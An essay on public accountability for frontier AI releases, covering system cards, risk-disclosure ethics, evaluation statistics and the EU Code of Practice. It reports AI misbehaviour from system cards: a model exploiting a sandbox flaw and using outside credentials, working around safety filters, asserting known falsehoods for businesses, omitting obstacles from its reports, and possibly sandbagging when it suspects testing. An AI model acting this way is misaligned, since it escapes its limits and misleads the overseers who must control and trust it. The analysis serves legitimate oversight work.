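# What AI developers owe the public when they release a model: published risk evaluations, mitigations and policy enforcement

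## What developers publish at release, and what makes it accountability

In a release report, the developer of an AI model describes the model's risks at about the time outsiders first get to use it. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides to release it, through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These reports usually cover which dangers the company tested for, what it found, which mitigations it added, and what it forbids users to do. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, and some laws now require them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. People still disagree about how much of this a developer owes the public, why, and whether the law should require it.

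The American developer Anthropic published one such report, its *System Card* (2026), on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are one model in two configurations. Fable is available to everyone and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser limits and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The *System Card* is about 210 pages long and has chapters on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's work as an agent on a computer, its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), its welfare, and its capabilities.

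Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some stated uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The ability to replace those experts is a capability threshold, a level that Anthropic set in advance and at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards.

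Much of the card is unflattering. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". Its monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters, and an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but Anthropic set the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the score, and it says it also ran most of the other evaluations in-house.

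The card gives less detail about Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. It covers the policy in one sentence and a link, and no heading in its table of contents concerns enforcement.

### From model cards to system cards

These documents descend from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card was to be a page or two accompanying a trained model, stating who made it, which uses it suited, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed for different groups of people. One of their examples, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed error rates by age and gender. The 2025 essay *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* compares model cards to nutrition labels on food.

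A system card covers more than the model. It also describes the filters, monitoring and usage rules around it, and the decision to release it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an influential early one for GPT-4 in March 2023. In about sixty pages, the company described what outside experts had got an early version of the model to do, and how the launch version behaved after further safety work. In the technical report on the same model, OpenAI declined to give its size, architecture, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. Disclosure had shifted from what a model was made of and whom it served badly, which the 2019 template covered, to what the model might help people do. The essay on Claude 4 attributes this shift to competitive pressure. That plausibly explains the missing technical details, but the new dangers gave developers a reason to write about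 safety whatever their rivals did.

The cards have since grown very long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads each one as it comes out, put the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 at 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Part of the added length comes from new subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has nearly thirty pages on monitorability, which is roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning, before it assesses dangerous capabilities. The names are still inconsistent. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, a program that classifies images has a "model card", the large models have "system cards", and several updates have only an "addendum" to an earlier card.

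A system card usually applies a safety framework to one model. The framework is the developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, applies the framework in a chapter titled "Preparedness Assessment". As quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI determined that both of its new models, Astra and Sol, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and the "High" level in biology and chemistry, and that Astra alone had reached "High" in AI self-improvement. These levels mean little without the framework, where a reader can look up what OpenAI said it would do at each level and then check whether the card describes it.

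### Giving an account and being held to account

Publishing this material can be called accountability in a loose sense of the word. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in a working paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, that people often use the term as a synonym for responsiveness and other contestable virtues. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the article that followed in 2007, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

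In an AI release, the actor is the developer, the conduct is its testing, safeguards and decision to release, and the account is the system card. The forum is whoever receives that account and can act on it. Because the last condition is only that the actor "may" face consequences, the relation can exist even if the forum never punishes anyone, so long as it could. Bovens counted informal consequences, such as bad publicity, as well as formal ones, such as fines. He also allowed that an actor might impose the obligation to give an account on itself, for example by volunteering for an audit.

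A published evaluation makes a developer accountable when someone can demand the evidence behind it and act if the testing was weak. Suppose a developer announces that its filter stopped 95 per cent of test requests for help with a dangerous virus. A virologist writes to ask how many requests there were, who wrote them, and whether the testers reworded the ones the filter stopped. The company does not answer, and the model stays on sale. The company has been transparent in publishing the figure, but nobody has held it to account. A public body could do so if it had the power to demand the test logs, find the testing too weak, and order the company to restrict the model until it had done better.

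Brandsma (2007), in *Accountability deficits in European 'Comitology' decision-making*, found the same split in the academic literature, between meanings centred on "giving account" and meanings centred on "holding to account". A system card gives an account. It is also close to a precondition for holding the developer to account, because a forum can ask few questions without information about the model.

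Publication sometimes seems to be enough to change a company's behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, originally described a safeguard, invisible to users, that made the model less effective at helping people build their own frontier models. Within an hour of the card being posted to the forum Hacker News, in a thread titled *System Card*, a commenter had quoted the passage. Two days later Anthropic amended the card to describe a different safeguard, which hands such requests to another of its models, much as its biology and cybersecurity filters do. The timing suggests that readers' reactions played a part, but doesn't prove it. If Anthropic had kept the hidden safeguard, readers could only have kept complaining or stopped using the model.

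### Who could act on a report

Users are the obvious forum for holding developers to account, since they can complain or move to a competitor. Some of what developers publish affects them directly. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a business instructs it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. That might matter to anyone talking to a shop's chatbot. But few customers will read 210 pages, and many do not know which model they are talking to. Shorter documents, such as the brief safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI published alongside the full card, help with the problem of length.

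Businesses that build on a model are better placed to hold its developer accountable, because they have contracts, payments they can withhold and staff to read what the developer publishes. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A firm that delegates work to them can respond by adding its own checks. But a firm is concerned with its own losses, and it may be content with a model that does its accounting reliably and is dangerous in other hands.

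Researchers can test whether a developer's findings hold up. Some work as third-party evaluators, organisations outside the company that test its models or check its claims, and their results do not always match the developer's. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological ability at the "High" level showed a slight decline from the previous model. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found both improvements and declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, a conjecture he could form only because OpenAI had published the conflicting results alongside its own. Researchers without special access are more limited, since the safeguards on the public version make it harder to measure what the model could do without them.

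For journalists, the useful part of a card is often a single admission deep inside it. In its disclosures on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, an article for the technology site eWeek, treated that as more consequential than the performance gains OpenAI was advertising. The press can question a company publicly and damage its reputation, which is a real but rather unpredictable consequence.

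Governments can do all of this and can also compel developers to cooperate. A legislature can summon executives, and a regulator with the right statute can demand documents or impose a fine. Governments can also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, examined both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 before or around their release. Testing gives an institute knowledge, but the power to stop a release has to come from another source.

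The last group is the people who never use the model. In early November 2026 OpenAI let only vetted security teams use its most capable cybersecurity model; two weeks later it put models of comparable ability on general sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. A bank's customer who has never had an OpenAI account might lose savings to such an attack, and she has no subscription to cancel in protest. She can read the system card and, if it alarms her, write to a newspaper or a member of parliament. People in her position are the largest of these groups, and they depend almost entirely on the others to question the developer.

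### What, to whom, when, and under what compulsion

Arguments about disclosure often treat four separate questions as one: what a developer should disclose, to whom, when, and what, if anything, should compel it to. A person can be lenient on one question and strict on another without contradicting themselves.

What developers should disclose depends partly on how much readers can learn from a single figure. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This may be a great improvement, but publishing only that result would have misled readers, even though it was accurate. Anthropic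 also disclosed that the new model voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models had, which, the company says, makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Who should receive the information is a separate question, because a developer can share it with some people without making it public. The risk report that accompanies the Fable 5.1 card is public in a redacted version. The concern that a detailed account of a biology test would help a terrorist is a reason not to publish the account on a website, but not a reason to withhold it from a government laboratory.

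Companies also tell different audiences different things, as a case from November shows. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes as a doubling of the pace of progress. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this threshold. Mowshowitz disputed this, citing an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace (95 per cent interval 1.62 to 2.28). By his account, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its stock-market listing the day after the release to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements appear compatible, since the card concerned the released model and the prospectus concerned the company's expected rate of progress. But prospective investors received the more worrying statement, and someone who relied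 on the card would have missed it.

Timing affects both of these. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI published an update on its safety preparations and promised more detail in the card at launch. Corrections can come later, as when Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it. A reader who has only the launch-day document cannot object before the release. A duty that begins at release also does not cover models that stay inside the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. OpenAI chose to explain its decision, but such a duty would not have required it to.

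A developer may be compelled to publish by a statute, a contract, its own promise or merely the expectation that a serious developer publishes something. Several of these can apply to the same document. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to publishing the findings of its tests for catastrophic risk. In the Fable 5.1 card, it also points to a separate compliance framework for California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. A reader of the card cannot easily tell which parts Anthropic would still publish without the law, or if it changed its policy.

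## Why the public might be owed this information

A bank customer who has never opened an OpenAI account has no contract with the company, so any claim she has to information about its models needs another basis. The four main candidates are that developers put her at risk, that makers of dangerous products must warn people, that those who hold power over others owe them reasons, and that developers have promised to report.

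To test these arguments, suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model. Its biologists have tested the model, with safeguards switched off, on planning tasks that someone making a biological weapon would face. The developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 60 per cent. The model scored 55 per cent, with a margin of error of seven points. The developer could publish nothing, a statement that the model is below the threshold, the score with its margin of error, or the tasks themselves.

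### Notice to people who bear the risk

The argument from risk has three premises. A developer that releases a model imposes a risk of serious harm on people who did not choose to take that risk. Anyone who imposes such a risk owes those people a chance to protect themselves or to object. They cannot use that chance if they do not know about the risk. So the developer owes them notice of it.

The second premise is the most contested. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) holds that every person has a right not to be exposed by others to certain risks of harm, though the people imposing the risks have rights too. Such a right could matter even when the risked harm does not occur. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe observes that Beth has wronged Adam on several plausible accounts.

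But a right against every risk would forbid almost everything, since sober drivers endanger pedestrians too. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *Risk Ethics* quotes the political philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked how slight a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. This is hard to answer for biological weapons, where the risk to each person may be tiny but the total large. Suppose that releasing the model adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the added risk to each of the world's eight billion people is about one in 80 million. A short car journey probably carries more risk than that, so it is hard to see which individual has a complaint.

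An alternative to relying on rights is to compare total harms with total benefits, but *Risk Ethics* points out that this method draws no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself for some gain and exposing someone else to it for the same gain. Most people think there is a distinction. Under this method, the model might easily pass if it also speeds up work on vaccines.

The problem of paralysis is less serious for a duty to give notice than for a right not to bear the risk at all, because a developer can tell people about a danger and still release the model. There still has to be a cut-off, because nobody would read endless notices. Here the developer has already set a public threshold for the level of ability it considers serious, so a result whose margin of error reaches that level seems worth mentioning.

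Endörfer, a philosopher writing on the same problem, puts more weight on compensation. On this view, banning highly beneficial activities would sacrifice too much, so requiring those who cause harm to pay for it may be the best compromise. If that is right, the developer might owe compensation after a harm without having owed the public any notice. This works badly for biological weapons. People killed in an attack cannot be compensated, the damages from a pandemic could exceed any company's assets, and survivors would struggle to show which model, if any, the attacker had used.

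Warning people about a risk doesn't make it acceptable, either. If Beth had phoned Adam before setting off, he could have stayed indoors, but it would still have been wrong for her to drive.

On this argument, the developer owes notice to everyone who bears the risk, in any country, whether or not they use the model. The notice should come before release, while an objection can still change something. This timing matters most for downloadable weights, which the developer cannot withdraw once they are released. The notice need only include the score, the margin, and what they imply about the chance of an attack, because people can object without seeing the tasks.

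Telling a regulator about a model's risks could help protect people, but it would not let them object for themselves. An individual can do little about a pandemic, while a health ministry can stockpile vaccines, so information meant for protection is more useful to the ministry. But people differ in how much risk they will accept, and a research project at Stockholm University argues that these attitudes affect the strength of a person's right against a risk. If so, neither a company nor a ministry can work out what people would accept without hearing from them.

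### The duty to warn

Courts have faced similar questions about ordinary products. According to FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels*, an American manufacturer generally has a duty to warn of a product's danger when it knows or should know of the danger, the danger arises in the product's usual and expected use, and users would not find it obvious. The analogy to AI models is natural, whether or not courts come to treat them as products, because a developer knows more about its model's dangers than the people who might suffer from them.

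FindLaw describes the duty to warn as covering not only a product's usual and expected uses but also unintended uses that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Making a weapon is hardly a usual use of a chatbot, but a company that has tested its model for biological weapons risks cannot easily deny that it foresaw that use. A bigger obstacle is that manufacturers must warn foreseeable users and sometimes bystanders, but not the general public, who would be the victims of a pandemic.

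In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California considered whether a company can meet its duty to warn by relying on someone else to pass the warning on. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe between 1969 and 1979. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that comes from inhaling asbestos. One of the companies he sued, Special Electric, had brokered sales of raw asbestos to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer that had known about the hazards since the 1930s.

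The court held that the buyer's knowledge was not enough. A supplier can leave the warning to an intermediary only if the intermediary knows or should know of the danger, from the supplier or otherwise, and the supplier actually and reasonably relies on it to warn the people downstream. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and how feasible it is to warn people directly. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's Supreme Court has adopted the same general standard of reasonableness.

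Suppose a developer reports a model's risks to a regulator in confidence, so that the regulator is in Johns-Manville's position. Because the danger is grave, the developer would have to ask what the regulator does with the information. A regulator that must keep company information confidential will not pass it on. The developer can also reach the public directly by posting a page on its website, whereas a company that ships raw asbestos in bulk cannot easily find the people who will eventually handle it. A confidential report would therefore fail the Californian test, at least if the public were among the people the developer had to warn.

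It is less clear what a warning would achieve. Telling someone who wants to make a weapon that the model scored 55 is closer to advertising than warning, because he wants a dangerous model. The American Law Institute's current summary of product law, which FindLaw quotes, treats a missing warning as a defect only where a reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided the harm. That suggests warning people who can act on the information, which the bank's customer could not. A company building a laboratory assistant on the model might decide to keep the filters on, and firms that make DNA to order might screen orders more carefully. They would need specific, practical information at release, and more if the developer later found that the danger was greater than it had thought.

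The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Quinn v. Ge* (2026) gives some support to the view that companies owe people safe products but not explanations. Every other day, Jo Ann Allen shook out and washed her husband's work clothes, which were dusty with asbestos from insulating General Electric turbines. She never visited the power plant where he worked, and she died of mesothelioma. The court held that someone in her position need not prove that the manufacturer owed her a duty when suing over a defective design, but must do so when suing over a missing warning. A person who never used a product can therefore bring a claim about its design more easily than one about its warnings.

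According to the legal review site Jotwell, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's summary, now think the difference between design defects and failures to warn has been exaggerated.

The objection also assumes that somebody can tell whether the product is safe. Courts usually decide this after an injury, when they can examine the victim's medical records. A model that scored 55 against a threshold of 60 is called safe because someone judged the remaining risk acceptable before anyone was hurt. An outsider can't check that judgement without knowing what it was based on, so somebody outside the company needs an explanation, though perhaps not everybody does.

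### Reasons from those who hold power

One argument for explaining decisions to everybody comes from political philosophy. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Someone governs when they settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. On this view, to be justified in governing, people must follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge, as well as having good aims. Lazar's publicity requirement is that the people they govern must be able to tell whether they meet the first two conditions, which is possible only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

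Lazar imagines a town that secretly selects 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The passer-by cannot tell whether the order comes from a constable or a busybody. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

Not everyone will accept that legitimacy depends on publicity. If a fire destroyed every record of a fair election, the winner would still seem to have the right to govern, even though nobody could prove the election was fair. A company that could explain its decisions but refuses to is in a worse position, because the election records were lost by accident, while the company's refusal gives people good reason to suspect it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adds that publicity affects sociological legitimacy, which is whether people in fact accept an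 institution. That would give a developer a reason to explain its decisions even if the philosophical claim were false.

It is harder to say whether a developer governs anyone. It arguably does when it decides which requests its model will refuse, and Lazar complains that GPT-4 refused requests on opaque grounds that were only obscurely related to OpenAI's terms of service. Releasing a model changes the risks that outsiders face but gives them no rules to follow. But by choosing 60 per cent as its threshold, the developer in the example decided how much risk everyone else would bear. A public body would normally make that decision for a new drug or a nuclear reactor, and Lazar notes that private companies often end up governing where states have failed to act. The argument seems to apply to the threshold and the decision to release, though less securely than it applies to refusals.

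Lazar argues that a developer cannot rely on its users' agreement to its terms, because users cannot consent on behalf of other people who are harmed, and because consent means little when there is no reasonable alternative.

Another reply compares safeguards to medical treatments. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand, so perhaps the public should care only about whether the safeguards work. Lazar points out that doctors can test treatments in randomised trials, and that doctor and patient usually want the same thing. But nobody can run a trial of biological attacks, and a developer that earns money by releasing the model does not reliably share the public's interests.

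The explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen work out which rules applied, whether the company followed them, and who decided, but it need not cover the model's inner workings. For the model that scored 55, the company would have to publish the threshold before the test and explain afterwards why it treated 55, give or take seven, as a pass. Lazar also wants explanations to show whether a small change could have reversed a decision. Here it could have, since a few better-worded prompts might have added five points. The public could not learn this from a bare statement that the model was "below the threshold".

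The tasks themselves could stay secret. Lazar accepts that publicity sometimes defeats a legitimate purpose, as when an army uses AI against its enemies. The army should then explain its decisions in a secure setting to the elected representatives who oversee it. A developer could presumably disclose dangerous details to elected representatives in the same way, or to a regulator, provided that the regulator answers to them.

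### Promises

A duty to publish takes much less theory to justify when it rests on a promise. If a developer tells the public that it will report the results of its risk evaluations, it is obliged to report them. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing its findings on catastrophic risk.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) counts as deceivers people who make promises they do not intend to keep. In her view, deceivers fail to treat others as moral equals because they exempt themselves from obligations they rely on others to meet. She distinguishes them from people who honestly take on tasks beyond their competence. By that standard, a developer that promised a report, meant to publish it and ran out of time has not deceived anyone, though it still owes the report.

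What the developer owes depends on what it promised. If it promised to publish all its results, it must publish the 55 and the margin by whatever date it gave. It can stay silent if it promised a report only when a model crosses the threshold. In that case, saying only that the model is below the threshold might keep the letter of the promise but mislead readers about how close the model came. Telling a regulator would not fulfill a promise made to the public.

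The weakness of this argument is that a company owes nothing if it made no promises, which gives companies with the most to hide a reason to promise as little as possible. A company can also change its policy, and if it announces the change in advance, the old promise probably no longer applies to future models. But someone who took a job there because of the old policy might reasonably feel cheated.

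### Whether publication informs anyone

All of this assumes that people learn something from what a company publishes. O'Neill, lecturing on British public services, doubted that they often do. She argued that deception does more than secrecy to destroy trust, and that publishing more information does not necessarily reduce deception. It can confuse readers with large amounts of unsorted material. It can also make writers less honest, because they know that everything they write will become public. Her examples include employers who write bland references. A biologist who expects rivals, journalists and lawyers to read her findings has similar reasons to be vague.

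Published targets can also distort the work. O'Neill observed that schools have reason to pick an examination board with easier papers, even when its syllabus is worse. A developer that has published a risk threshold of 60 has a similar reason to prefer a test on which its model scores 55.

Her evidence about trust is thin. She noted that reported mistrust had grown while openness advanced, but she also argued that opinion polls are a poor guide to whom people actually trust. Her more useful point is that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and check it. She wanted institutions to be judged by people who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and who report what they find.

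In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford make a related criticism of efforts to open up algorithms. They argue that people sometimes assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. In the invented test, for example, the biologists read every answer and still do not know what a cleverer questioner could have got out of the model. This is a good reason for a developer to publish both the score and how hard its testers tried.

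GSDRC's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* gives an example of public knowledge failing to change policy. Public-interest groups in the United States publicised government payments to farmers and got impressive press coverage, yet payments to large agribusinesses went up. But neither this example nor O'Neill's argument justifies withholding information. Her expert judges need information to do their work, and people who know about the subsidies can at least complain about them.

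### The public or the state

These criticisms strengthen the case that developers should report to governments instead of the public. A state laboratory could repeat the test in private, and its government might order stronger safeguards. Most citizens could not tell whether a result of 55, plus or minus seven, should worry them. GSDRC finds that the most meaningful answers come from public and civil-society bodies that can investigate institutions as well as reveal existing data.

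Governments should publish their budgets even though most citizens cannot assess them, because economists and journalists can. The same reasoning applies to risk evaluations, since the public includes virologists who do not work for the government. A government may also have its own reasons for staying quiet, such as wanting the model for its army or wanting a domestic company to beat foreign rivals. If only the company and one agency know about the 55, nobody else can ask the agency why it allowed the release.

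An engineered virus would also spread to countries whose governments had received no report. Lazar's argument gives people there little claim to the information, because it concerns what the powerful owe to the political community that authorises them. The argument from risk does cover them, since they could catch the virus too. The developer could brief every government in the world, but information shared that widely would soon leak.

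In the example, the developer should probably publish the score, the threshold, the margin of error and its reasons for going ahead before it releases the model. It should give the tasks and the model's answers to a government laboratory that can repeat the test. The best reason for withholding even the score is that attackers could use it to choose which model to try. That risk is real but probably small, because attackers can already try any model on general sale. People who might object to the release, however, have no other way to learn the result.

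## Publishing risk evaluations so that others can check them

Suppose a virologist wants to dispute the release of a model that scored 55 per cent against a threshold of 60. She needs to follow the company's reasoning from its fear about biological weapons to the score, and from the score to the release. That reasoning usually has seven steps. The company describes a way the model could lead to harm, chooses relevant tests, tries to draw out the model's best performance, scores the answers, compares the scores with what people can do, concludes that the model is above or below a capability threshold, and decides whether to release it. Careful work at the later steps does not correct a mistake made at an early one.

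### From a threat to a test

A threat scenario specifies who might do the harm, what they already know and own, and which part of the work the model would do for them. A student who wants to copy a known virus needs patient help at the laboratory bench. A state laboratory trying to design a new virus already employs skilled bench workers and needs ideas they have not had. A model might help the student but not the state laboratory, so a reader told only that it poses "little biological risk" cannot tell which of them the company had in mind.

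Testers use exam questions or work on harmless organisms as substitutes for asking a model to help build a real weapon. They assume that a model that does badly on the substitute would do badly at the real thing. The company should publish its reasons for that assumption, along with a few sample tasks, so that readers can judge whether a low score might mean only that the test measured some other skill.

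Readers also need to know whether the test answers could have been in the model's training data. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities already published by others, and Help Net Security reported that it rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them. Some of that score may reflect memorisation, depending on how many of the vulnerabilities became public before the training data ended. OpenAI avoided this problem in a test called Bio-Probe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

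Tests also become less informative as models improve. Mowshowitz considers ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests in the card for Mythos 5.2, essentially saturated, meaning scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A saturated test can still show that a model is dangerous, but not how much more dangerous it is than the last one.

### Attempts and effort

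Suppose a company reports that its model failed to design a working attack. If the model made 20 independent attempts and failed every time, its true success rate could still be fairly high. The usual way to find out how high is to look for the rate *p* at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 14 per cent. With no successes in 300 attempts, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers. "The model failed the test" describes both results, although the first is compatible with a model that succeeds one time in seven.

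A rate of 1 per cent isn't always reassuring either. An attacker who makes 300 attempts at that rate has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters a great deal in hacking, where the attacker can run each attempt and see whether it works, but less in biology, where finding out which of 300 protocols is correct could take years of laboratory work.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but they may not be. Three hundred attempts might mean one try at each of 300 tasks, or 15 tries at each of 20 tasks. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, repeating it adds no information, and with 20 tasks the bound goes back up to 14 per cent.

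Testers cannot make up for poor elicitation by running more attempts. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time with a clumsy prompt and 10 per cent of the time with a good one. Testers who use the clumsy prompt 300 times have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and could then honestly report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the model's success rate. An attacker with the better prompt would succeed about once in every ten tries. Readers therefore need to know what prompts and tools the testers gave the model, how long they let it reason, whether they removed its tendency to refuse, and how much time they spent trying to improve its performance.

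The right settings for an evaluation depend on the claim it supports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company measures safe behaviour, such as refusing disallowed requests, at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capabilities at the highest setting, to get an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but a reader who puts the two results side by side is combining the model's refusals after brief thinking with its performance after long thinking.

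Refusals complicate the scoring too. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, it scores 36 per cent if refusals count as failures and 60 per cent if they are left out. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the higher one is closer to what someone who defeated the refusals would get, though the refused questions might be harder than the rest. If a company publishes only one score without saying how it counted refusals, readers can't tell which it is, and in this example the two differ by 24 points.

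### Comparing the model with people

A score on a specialist test means little to most readers until they know how people do on it. The most direct comparison is an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reported that Anthropic had run one such trial and six other AI companies had run none. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

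Groups of that size can detect only large effects. Suppose two of eight people produce a workable plan without the model and five of eight produce one with it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would put at least five of those seven successes in the group with the model about 16 per cent of the time. A company could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", but a reader who knew the size of the groups would not find that very reassuring.

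Question-and-answer tests use a simpler baseline, the score of human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). To interpret that gap, a reader would want to know how long the experts had, what they could look up, and whether the questions fell within their own specialities. Outscoring virologists on the test also does not show that the model can do a virologist's job.

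### From a score to a decision

Developers most often leave out the reasoning that connects test results to a conclusion about risk. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, criticized reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that models often did well on tests of dangerous abilities, and that the companies then concluded the models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining why. He also argued that the companies' tests understated what their models could do, and that the companies published too little for an outsider to tell by how much.

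There are two good replies to this criticism, though neither fully answers it. The first is that a weak test does less damage when the company assumes its model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their best models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so at that level nobody has to rely on a score that suggests a model is safe. The next level up remains in dispute, and the companies still say their models fall short of it.

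The other reply is that no single score could settle the matter, because making a weapon takes many skills. Anthropic has moved in this direction. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This seems a sound way to think about risk, but it makes the conclusion harder to check because an overall assessment has no pass mark. A company can address this by describing in advance the kind of evidence that would change its mind.

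A company needs to explain its decision to release a model, as well as publish the evaluation results. Good filters can make a model safe enough to release even if it is above a risk threshold, and releasing a model can still be a bad idea when it is below every threshold. If the company doesn't say who made the decision, what residual risk they accepted and what would have stopped them, readers cannot tell whether the evaluations influenced the decision.

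### What the European code asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives the fullest specification of such a report. Developers can follow it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and sets out a process much like the seven steps. Signatories commit to identifying risks, writing scenarios for each, running evaluations, estimating the risk, setting criteria for what is acceptable, and deciding whether to go ahead. They record all of this in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting the model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.4 set out most of the report's contents.

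Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it built the model, what the model can do, how it expects people to use it, and which versions it will offer, including how their safeguards differ. The company must also describe how it intends the model to behave and supply the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed, and to explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to what Stein-Perlman found missing. For example, a company might write that its justification depends on the model being unable to troubleshoot failed experiments. Anyone could then refute that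 justification by showing that the model can troubleshoot them.

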